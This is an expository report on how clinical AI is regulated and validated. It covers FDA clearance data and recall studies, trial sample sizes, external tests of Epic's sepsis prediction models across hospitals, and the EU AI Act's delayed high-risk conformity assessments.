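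The maker of the stroke software might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. Its plan could specify a set of test scans and require the new version to reach 90% sensitivity without losing specificity. If the new version reached only 88%, the company could not release it under the plan. Detecting bleeding as well would be a new use, so the company would have to go back to the FDA before adding it.

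These plans save work for both sides, but the company now checks each update itself, and the FDA approves the test without seeing the result. Unless the plan requires fresh data, a company could also keep passing a test on scans from 2024 after hospitals' patients and scanners have changed. It is hard to tell how many companies use these plans. Alshahrani found only two device names that mention one, but companies have little reason to mention a plan in a device's name.

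### What companies reported testing

Windecker and colleagues reviewed the FDA's published decision summaries for all 903 AI devices listed by August 2024. They found a clinical performance study reported for 505 devices (55.9%) and a statement that the company had not done one for 218 (24.1%). The summaries for the remaining 180 (19.9%) contained neither.

Windecker and colleagues identified 193 of the 505 studies as retrospective, meaning that the company used existing records. Another 41 followed patients forward without randomising them, and 12 were randomised. The summaries did not give a design for the other 259. Only 145 studies reported results separately by sex, and 117 by age, so a hospital with many patients over 80 often cannot learn from the FDA's files whether the device works for them.

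Some of the 218 devices may not have needed a clinical study. For example, if the AI only reduces noise in a scanner's images, engineers can test it by scanning an object whose contents they know. The 180 summaries that leave out whether a study was done are harder to excuse, since including this would have taken only one sentence.

The summaries for the 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023 have similar gaps. Of these, 323 gave no study design and only 31 described the demographics of the people studied. Six reported data from randomised trials, and three reported patient outcomes. Most of these devices are also among the 903, so the two reviews cover largely the same files. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 22.8% of orthopaedic devices had no clinical testing, close to the figure for all devices.

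In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They used the trial registrations linked from the FDA's pages and a database of medical papers. They found registered trials for 34 devices. Twelve had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed paper. Only three trials had a main outcome that directly affects patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently.

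Most of the other trials measured accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Twenty-five of the 34 trials enrolled 500 people or fewer, and companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials.

The paper's title claims more than this method can establish. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not systematically search for unregistered studies and had no access to companies' private ones. Windecker and colleagues found 53 devices with a prospective or randomised study among only 903, so the 34 registered trials clearly do not cover all prospective testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues also did not compare these devices with ones without AI, which might have done just as badly. But even if their search missed nine out of every ten outcome trials, the total would be about 30, or 2% of the devices.

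### Why recalls are a weak measure of harm

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for company type, clearance period and specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), which is consistent with thin testing letting faulty devices through.

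A later analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), reaches a much less certain conclusion. It re-examined the 903 devices in Windecker's study, 43 of which had been recalled by their manufacturers. The raw recall rate was 7.8% for devices whose manufacturer had done no clinical study and 2.6% for devices whose manufacturer had done one.

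Much of that difference shrank when Ren and colleagues accounted for other features of the devices. For devices whose summaries did not say whether a study existed, they estimated a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning that a recall was 39% more likely at any given time. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, or from a slightly lower risk to more than triple the risk. They still call this a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. For a typical radiology device with no safety problems on record, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals overlapped almost entirely. With only 43 recalled devices, it is hard to separate the effect of testing from other factors.

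Ren and colleagues found the strongest association with hardware. Devices that combined software with equipment had 4.45 times the hazard of recall of software alone (1.92 to 10.66). Equipment has more parts that can break. One AI device on the FDA's list was recalled because its probe handle could crack, and that counts the same as a recall for a wrong diagnosis.

Some of the worst AI errors may never lead to a recall. If software misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later and nobody may trace the delay to the software. The reports of harm that the FDA receives are also poor. For the 691 older devices, the agency had received reports of 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death, all involving just 36 devices. Alshahrani cites an analysis of 943 such reports, which lacked so much context that it was difficult to tell whether the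 AI was at fault.

Recalls also depend on how many units a company sells and how closely it monitors them. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies may also have more customers to complain and more staff to record the complaints. A company that monitors its devices closely could therefore have more recalls than a careless competitor but harm fewer patients.

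Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate event, so one fault could count several times. They also left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, although such updates are a natural way to fix an AI model. According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. But the vast majority of devices that were not recalled had not gone through them either.

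### What outcome trials would cost

Trials can show whether devices help patients, which recalls can't. Abulibdeh and colleagues want companies to test each device on existing data from diverse patients before clearance, run a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and run a trial at several hospitals after clearance, with at least 2,000 people and outcomes that matter to patients.

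The number of patients a trial needs depends mainly on the size of the benefit. Let p₁ be the share of patients who have a bad outcome without the device and p₂ the share who have one with it. The number needed in each arm of the trial is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 1.96, the trial has at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of that size. If the device cuts bad outcomes from 10% to 8%, n is 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 patients per arm, so a two-arm trial needs about 6,400. The last column below is based on one trial for each of 300 devices a year, slightly fewer than the FDA authorised in 2025.

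| Bad outcomes without and with the device | Patients per arm | Patients a year for 300 devices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 260,000 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 | 1.9 million |
| 10% and 9% | 13,500 | 8.1 million |
| 1% and 0.8% | 35,000 | 21 million |

Preventing a fifth of bad outcomes would be impressive for software that only flags scans, so the second row is fairly optimistic. The proposed minimum of 2,000 patients would keep the yearly total down to 600,000, but it would often be too small. A trial of that size has only about a 35% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 10% to 8%. Abulibdeh and colleagues also want results for separate groups of patients, which are harder to establish because each group is smaller than the whole trial.

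About a quarter of the entries on the FDA's list are repeats, so trials covering 300 authorisations might need to test only 220 devices on 1.4 million patients. Hospitals could also avoid recruiting patients one by one by switching the software on in randomly chosen wards and taking outcomes from ordinary records. But patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so this kind of trial needs more patients, by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 patients per ward, even a correlation of 0.01 about doubles the number needed.

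Running a trial for every device is therefore unrealistic. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that by the time a trial ends, the company may have replaced the tested version.

The usual argument is that riskier devices should need stronger evidence. Software that sharpens a scan might need only laboratory tests, while software that influences who gets treated should have a trial. If one device in ten needed a trial, the resulting 30 trials a year would require about 190,000 patients, which is a lot but which health systems could plausibly manage.

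This reply works only if somebody sorts the devices well. The FDA's existing risk classes would not do that, because all 691 of the older devices were in class II, the middle class. It would be better to sort devices by what a doctor does with the output and how many patients it reaches, for the same reason that banks should look hardest at models with many dependents. Companies could also share trials. A few large trials could show whether early alerts help stroke patients, and makers of the 85 later products would then need to show only that each was about as accurate and as fast as the products in those trials.

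The numbers support matching evidence to risk, but that principle doesn't justify the current amount of testing. If only a tenth of the 1,357 devices warranted an outcome trial, there should be about 136 such trials, but Abulibdeh and colleagues found three.

Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which clearances expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data. Companies could then earn money while they gathered evidence, and devices that were never backed by that evidence would leave the market. But FDA staff would have to review a second file for every device.

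### Reviewers' time and software outside device review

The FDA may not have reviewers to spare. In March 2025, the US health department announced large cuts to the agency's staff, though it said device reviewers would keep their jobs. *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025) mentions that year's workforce changes but does not blame them for the long gap, starting in September 2024, between updates of the AI list.

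Authorisations of AI devices rose by 43% in 2025, and the total for the first half of 2026 was slightly higher than for the first half of 2025. These counts don't measure how much time each review took, and reviewers can keep up with more applications by reading each one faster. If total review hours for AI devices had stayed the same in 2025, each authorised device would have received about 30% less time than in 2024.

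The FDA can also reduce its workload by reviewing fewer kinds of software. Under a law passed in 2016, decision-support software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision.
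- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation without having to rely mainly on the software.

The first condition keeps the stroke software under FDA review no matter how clearly it shows the basis for its results, and is probably one reason why radiology dominates the list. The fourth is hard for AI to meet because a doctor can check a recommendation that cites a guideline and three test results, but not one from a model with thousands of inputs, like Stanford's own mortality model.

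The FDA's 2022 guidance generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency relaxed this position in January 2026 and now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

This may be sensible for a tool that reminds a doctor of the standard antibiotic. It also gives vendors a reason to design and describe their products so they stay outside device review. A vendor that succeeds needs no predicate, performance file or change control plan, and can update its model whenever it likes. A hospital that buys the product then has to decide whether to test it itself, as Stanford did with its mortality models.

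## The Epic sepsis alarm and testing in each hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018, Epic, whose mortality model the Stanford team audited, added a model to its patient-records software that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hospitals could set it to alert staff whenever a score reached a chosen threshold. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model, according to Fierce Healthcare. University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model that June. They wrote that little information about its performance was public, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

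### Michigan's test and Epic's reply

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63.

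With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already treated many of these sepsis patients promptly. Wong and colleagues (2021) found that the model flagged just 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 patients flagged.

Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

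Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to act. The model was therefore weakest before clinicians acted, when a warning would have been most useful. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria.

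Epic disputed the 2021 results in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. But Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan Medicine's operations committee chose the threshold of 6 for its alerts, and that Epic recommended 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than 67% of cases. The AUC would not have changed, because it takes every possible threshold into account.

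Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This is a better argument, because an early warning could have saved some of them. Whether it justifies flagging nearly 7,000 patients depends on what else staff would have done with the time spent checking them.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and evaluates the new version over 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it first. The table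 compares the four systems, each at the threshold where the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
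| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and Epic's own figures for it (0.83 to 0.86) were close to the independent ones. Even so, at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues (2026) left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before having a blood count (see the last row of the table). The model could not have warned anyone about those patients. If they are counted as missed, the share of cases caught in Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

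In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version in shadow mode at three hospitals around Boston, without retraining it. The AUC was 0.86 by the usual method, which takes each patient's highest score. That method overstates the model's accuracy, because most patients without sepsis go home within hours and have little time to set off a false alarm. When they instead tested, hour by hour, whether a recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62.

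This study is a preprint from one region. Retraining probably helps. In another shadow-mode test, at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, a retrained copy of the model had an AUC of 0.84 over an eight-hour horizon (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026).

### Why results differ between hospitals

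Patient mix affects the share of alerts that are correct, even when the model works equally well everywhere. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 12% of other patients. About 27% of flagged patients have sepsis in a hospital where 7% of all patients develop it, compared with about 9% in a hospital where 2% do.

Sepsis is also harder to detect in sicker patients, because cancer or kidney disease can look like sepsis in the data. The original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A higher sepsis rate by itself makes an alert more likely to be right, but a higher rate of false alarms can outweigh that. MetroHealth had the least sepsis of the four systems in the table, but its alerts were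 right more often than Michigan's because the model wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis, against 17% at Michigan. Performance also varied within Mass General Brigham, where the eight-hour AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care.

The result also depends on how a hospital defines sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits. The share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital could choose the definition that makes its model look best, and two hospitals may report different results only because they define sepsis differently.

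Hospitals also differ in how quickly they run tests and how staff respond. If a laboratory returns blood counts slowly, the model takes longer to produce a reliable score. An alert two hours before onset may help where a nurse can see the patient at once, but not where the only doctor on duty is in surgery. Each hospital therefore has to set its own threshold. In Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have missed many of the cases that a threshold of 14 caught.

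### What false alarms cost a ward

In the 2021 study, the model flagged about 22 patients a day, 19 of whom did not have sepsis. If each check took 15 minutes, staff would have spent more than five hours a day checking flagged patients instead of caring for others, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

By the queueing formula used earlier, if a lone nurse goes from being busy 80% of the time to 85%, the average wait for that nurse grows by about 40%. Nurses see urgent patients first, so the delay falls mostly on people who seem stable, some of whom may be getting worse. A fault in a sepsis model can therefore cause a small cascade, in which it diverts staff attention and harms a patient with a blood clot whom the model never flagged.

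Staff may also learn to dismiss the alarm, even when it is right. Others may trust it too much and worry less about patients it has not flagged. Wong and colleagues (2026) did not measure deaths or other effects on patients, so their study cannot show how often this happens. Hospitals don't have to report such cases centrally, according to Pew Charitable Trusts.

A common remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend this and calculated that eight hours of silence would substantially reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the correct alert is then silenced.

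A hospital could instead use a patient's first alert to put them on a watch list for the rest of their stay. With this approach, staff at the four health systems would have had to follow up four to eight alerts for each true case, compared with 21 to 35 if they were looking for sepsis within 12 hours. The watch list is less useful for deciding whom to treat immediately.

### How many patients a local test needs

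Since results vary so much, Wong and colleagues (2026) advise each health system to validate the model locally. The difficulty is finding enough sepsis cases. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

cases. For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246. If 7% of admitted patients develop sepsis, that takes about 3,500 admissions, or 21 months at a hospital with 2,000 admissions a year. For a group that makes up 10% of patients and has the same rate of sepsis, it would take more than 17 years. Epic replaced the original model after four.

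Very small hospitals need even longer to collect enough cases. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months under one definition, but only 31 under another. At the average rate for the two, one hospital would need over two years to collect 246 cases under the first definition and over seven under the second. Even a larger system can have too few cases when it splits its results by group. Tuttle and colleagues found that the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34, but with only 54 such cases, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

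A small hospital can still rule out a terrible model quickly with a much smaller test, though it will struggle to tell a good model from a mediocre one. The hospital with 2,000 admissions would see 30 sepsis cases in under three months. A model with 80% sensitivity should catch about 24 of them, while one as weak as the original was in Michigan would catch about 10. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a gap that wide.

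The test is easiest before the alarm goes live, when a hospital can run the model in shadow mode. The four health systems in the table already relied on the old version for patient care, so Wong and colleagues (2026) could not silence both versions and compare them fairly. Hospitals that switch on a model and plan to test it later may face the same problem.

### Drift after deployment

A model that passes a local test can still get worse. A hospital may open a cancer ward, buy a faster blood analyser or change how nurses record breathing rates, and each of these alters the data the model receives. Dutta and colleagues checked the AUC weekly and found no drift, but they followed the model for less than six months and did not change it.

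An alarm can also change the outcomes that a hospital uses to judge it. The four-system study's definition of sepsis required an order for a culture, such as a blood test for bacteria, and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient who turns out not to be infected, the alert may count as a correct prediction. If an alert instead leads to early treatment that prevents organ failure, the patient does not meet the definition, and the successful warning counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of sepsis stayed close to its past level after the new version went live, which suggests that neither effect was large there. They add that this problem has no standard solution.

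The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) urges hospitals to evaluate their models continuously. A small hospital with 2,000 admissions a year sees only about 35 sepsis cases a quarter, so a quarterly sensitivity estimate of 80% has a margin of error of 13 percentage points either way. A fall to 70% could go unnoticed for a year or more. It would be more practical to track measures that can be calculated without sepsis cases, such as the number of alerts a day or the share of patients with no blood count. A sudden change in these would not prove that the model has got worse, but it would give staff a reason to check.

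### Which hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test than those that used their records vendor's. This is worrying because the federal survey below found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI get some of it from their records vendor.

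More recent figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), published by ONC, the federal office for health information technology. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. The next table shows the share of those hospitals that had tested all or most of their models.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias |
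|---|---|---|
| All, 2023 | 63% | 44% |
| All, 2024 | 71% | 57% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system, 2024 | 76% | 62% |
| Independent, 2024 | 41% | 31% |
| Critical access (small and remote), 2024 | 59% | 47% |

The overall trend is encouraging, but independent hospitals made no clear progress, and their accuracy figure was 44% in 2023. Fewer of them use predictive AI (37%, against 86% of hospitals in systems), which limits the damage for now. The original sepsis model may also suit them best. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the researchers who compared the model across hospitals thought such models "may be most useful at lower-acuity hospitals". Some of the hospitals that would benefit most from the model could therefore be among the least able to check it.

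The survey probably overstates how thorough testing is. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited replied, although ONC weighted the answers to correct for nonresponse. The question was whether a hospital had evaluated its models on data "from your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes if its parent had tested the model at a big teaching hospital. The survey also didn't cover how many patients the test included or whether it came before the model went live.

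### Pooled data, shared laboratories and vendors

Hospitals could reach the required number of cases faster by pooling their data. Ten hospitals with 2,000 admissions each would together see 246 sepsis cases in about two months, and enough cases for a 10% subgroup in 21 months. They could do this without sharing patient records, as in the four-system study, where each system analysed its own patients and shared only the results. But a pooled average can hide poor performance at one hospital, as an average AUC of 0.87 would have hidden Michigan's 0.82. Pooling works best among hospitals with similar patients, and each hospital should still run its own 30-case check.

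Shared assurance laboratories would go further by having outside organisations test a model on data from several hospitals and publish the results, so that a small hospital would not have to start its own testing from nothing. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include large hospital systems and technology companies, proposed a national network of these laboratories.

Critics of the plan questioned the laboratories' independence. A large teaching hospital that runs a laboratory may also sell its own models or partner with a company whose product it tests. If developers pay for testing, a laboratory has a reason to please them, and a small company may not be able to afford the fee. If hospitals pay, the independent hospitals that most need the help are likely to drop out. Public money or a levy on all vendors would weaken the objections to either arrangement, though somebody would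 still have to choose the laboratories.

The history of the sepsis model suggests that a laboratory could do well at finding design faults. The original model relied on doctors' own actions, and because this fault was part of its design, every customer got it. One competent laboratory could have found it in 2018, before hundreds of hospitals switched the model on. But no laboratory could have worked out that Michigan should set the new version's threshold at 14, because that depends on Michigan's patients.

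Local testing may also take less work than its opponents fear. If each of the 95 organisations using the new version spent the 115 hours that Stanford's audits took per department, the total would be about 11,000 hours, or a year's work for six people. This covers only one audit per organisation and excludes the time spent waiting for cases, but it is a small amount of labour for software that monitors patients in 731 hospitals. An independent hospital, however, would have to find the 115 hours without other hospitals to share the work.

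Vendor-run monitoring would take the least work, because the vendor already supplies the software and could build in a monthly report comparing scores with outcomes at every site. Epic's figures held up well for the new version, which is a reason to trust vendors with more of this work, but not for the original. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's original analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Even so, hospitals relying on an automatic report built on Epic's old definition would have kept seeing good results for the model. It would be safer for vendors to do the calculations while hospitals or an outside body choose the definition and see the results for every site.

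### AI scribes

All these methods depend on comparing a model's predictions with later outcomes. AI scribes, which hospitals and clinics have adopted quickly, instead turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note for the medical record. As with a bank's credit memo, there is no single correct version to compare the draft with. The usual safeguard is that the doctor reads and signs it, but a tired doctor can easily miss an omission.

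To test the scribe locally, somebody would have to compare its drafts with recordings. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, estimating that rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 notes, or 125 hours of checking at ten minutes each. That is slightly more time than one of the Stanford audits took, and the hospital would have to repeat at least part of the work when the vendor changes the underlying language model. The federal survey asked only about predictive models, so a hospital could truthfully report that it tests all of them without having checked its scribe.

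An error in a note can also reach other models. The sepsis model's inputs include a patient's diagnoses, so if a scribe writes down a condition the patient does not have and the doctor adds it to the record, the sepsis score may change. A validator who tests the two products separately would not see why.

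## The EU's postponed checks on high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to assess AI systems that could seriously harm people before selling them. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. On 27 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explained in its preamble that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities and assessors.

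### What a provider has to show

National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* describes two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and essential services.

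Under Articles 8 to 15, the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) must then manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, keep logs, give users instructions, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product.

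A lender cannot tell from this how accurate a credit score has to be. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in these details. European standards bodies write them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and a provider that follows a standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A provider without a standard can still comply, but it has to devise its own tests and defend them if an authority objects.

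In the first of the two assessment routes, called internal control, the provider checks its own work. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. Nobody outside the company has to see any of this before the first sale.

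In the second route, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Notified bodies are assessors, mostly private companies, that a member state has authorised. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, whereas in the US the FDA's own staff review medical devices.

### Which route applies

| System | Why it is high-risk | Who assesses it | Duties start |
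|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 5 | The provider, under Article 43(2) | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of critical infrastructure | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 2 | The provider, under Article 43(2) | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | Article 6(1) and Annex I | A notified body, under Article 43(3) | 2 August 2028 |

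The first two rows follow from Article 43(2), reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*, which assigns the AI systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to internal control. Under this procedure, a provider can approve its own model for a water network without outside review, even though a fault in the model could harm a whole city.

The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component. An AI system that stops chlorine dosing at a waterworks when levels get too high would qualify, because its purpose is to prevent harm. One that just schedules the pumps to save electricity would qualify only if its failure could endanger people.

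Providers of Annex III systems can also conclude that their system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. They have to document this conclusion and register the system, but they don't need an authority's approval first. This gives them an incentive to treat their systems as exempt, similar to US banks' incentive to move AI systems out of the model inventory.

For a medical device, the notified body adds the AI requirements to its ordinary assessment. A device that its manufacturer may certify without a notified body is not high-risk under Article 6(1), so that article does not make it subject to these requirements.

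Biometric systems (point 1) are the only Annex III systems that may need a notified body. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, a provider that has applied harmonised standards can either assess its own system or use a notified body. Without standards, it has to use a notified body. Some product laws similarly let manufacturers assess their own products only if they have followed harmonised standards. Late standards therefore also create more work for notified bodies.

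### How the deadline slipped

In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The Commission also missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and was still consulting on a draft in June.

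Member states were meanwhile struggling to appoint enforcers. This also held up the supply of assessors, known as notified bodies, because a national authority has to designate them. Notified bodies also need specialised staff. The Omnibus lists eight kinds of AI technology, with separate codes for systems that process images, systems that process text and generative AI. A notified body has to specify which kinds it wants to assess, so one competent to check tumour-detection software may not be able to assess a chatbot for patients.

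The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Negotiations failed in late April 2026, and Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that publication, on 24 July, came at the last minute. Until then, a credit-scoring company had to prepare for the August 2026 deadline in case the law wasn't ready in time.

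### What happened with medical devices

The EU had already required outside assessments before there were enough assessors. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made many manufacturers get new certificates from notified bodies, which themselves needed a new designation. The next table combines the *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) and *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) from Team-NB, an association of notified bodies whose members had issued about 81% of all certificates under the regulation by 2025. The last two columns are running totals for its members.

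| Year | Notified bodies in the EU | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

The number of notified bodies almost tripled, but the gap between applications and certificates still grew every year. By 2025, eight years after the law was passed, the gap had nearly stopped growing. Some of the growth in both columns came from Team-NB gaining members.

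A survey for the Commission covers all 52 notified bodies. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), they reported 32,898 applications and 18,010 certificates by 28 February 2026, compared with 12,177 certificates a year earlier. That leaves a difference of 14,888, and the yearly output was 5,833. If no new applications arrived, clearing the difference would take

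14,888 / 5,833 ≈ 2.6 years.

This probably overstates the backlog. The applications include 989 refusals and 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, and some notified bodies changed how they counted during the year. Without the refusals and change requests, 4,175 applications remain, or about nine months' work. But that estimate is too low because it excludes every change request while still counting the certificates that some of them produced. Nearly half of all certificates were not first-time ones.

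Some of the open applications are also ordinary work in progress. If each certificate takes 15 months, notified bodies that issue 5,833 a year will always have about 7,300 applications open.

Fifteen months is a realistic estimate for certification. Of the notified bodies that had issued certificates for quality management alone, 62% typically took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract to issuing the certificate. When the certificate also covered a product, 41% took longer than 18 months.

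More assessors would shorten assessments only somewhat. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, the notified body has the file for 42% of the time and the manufacturer has it for the other 58%. Halving the notified body's share of a 15-month assessment would save about three months. Manufacturers also send incomplete files, and only 14 of the 52 notified bodies considered more than half of their submissions complete. Notified bodies rarely cited a lack of resources as a reason for refusing an application, but an overloaded one may be more likely to delay an application than refuse it.

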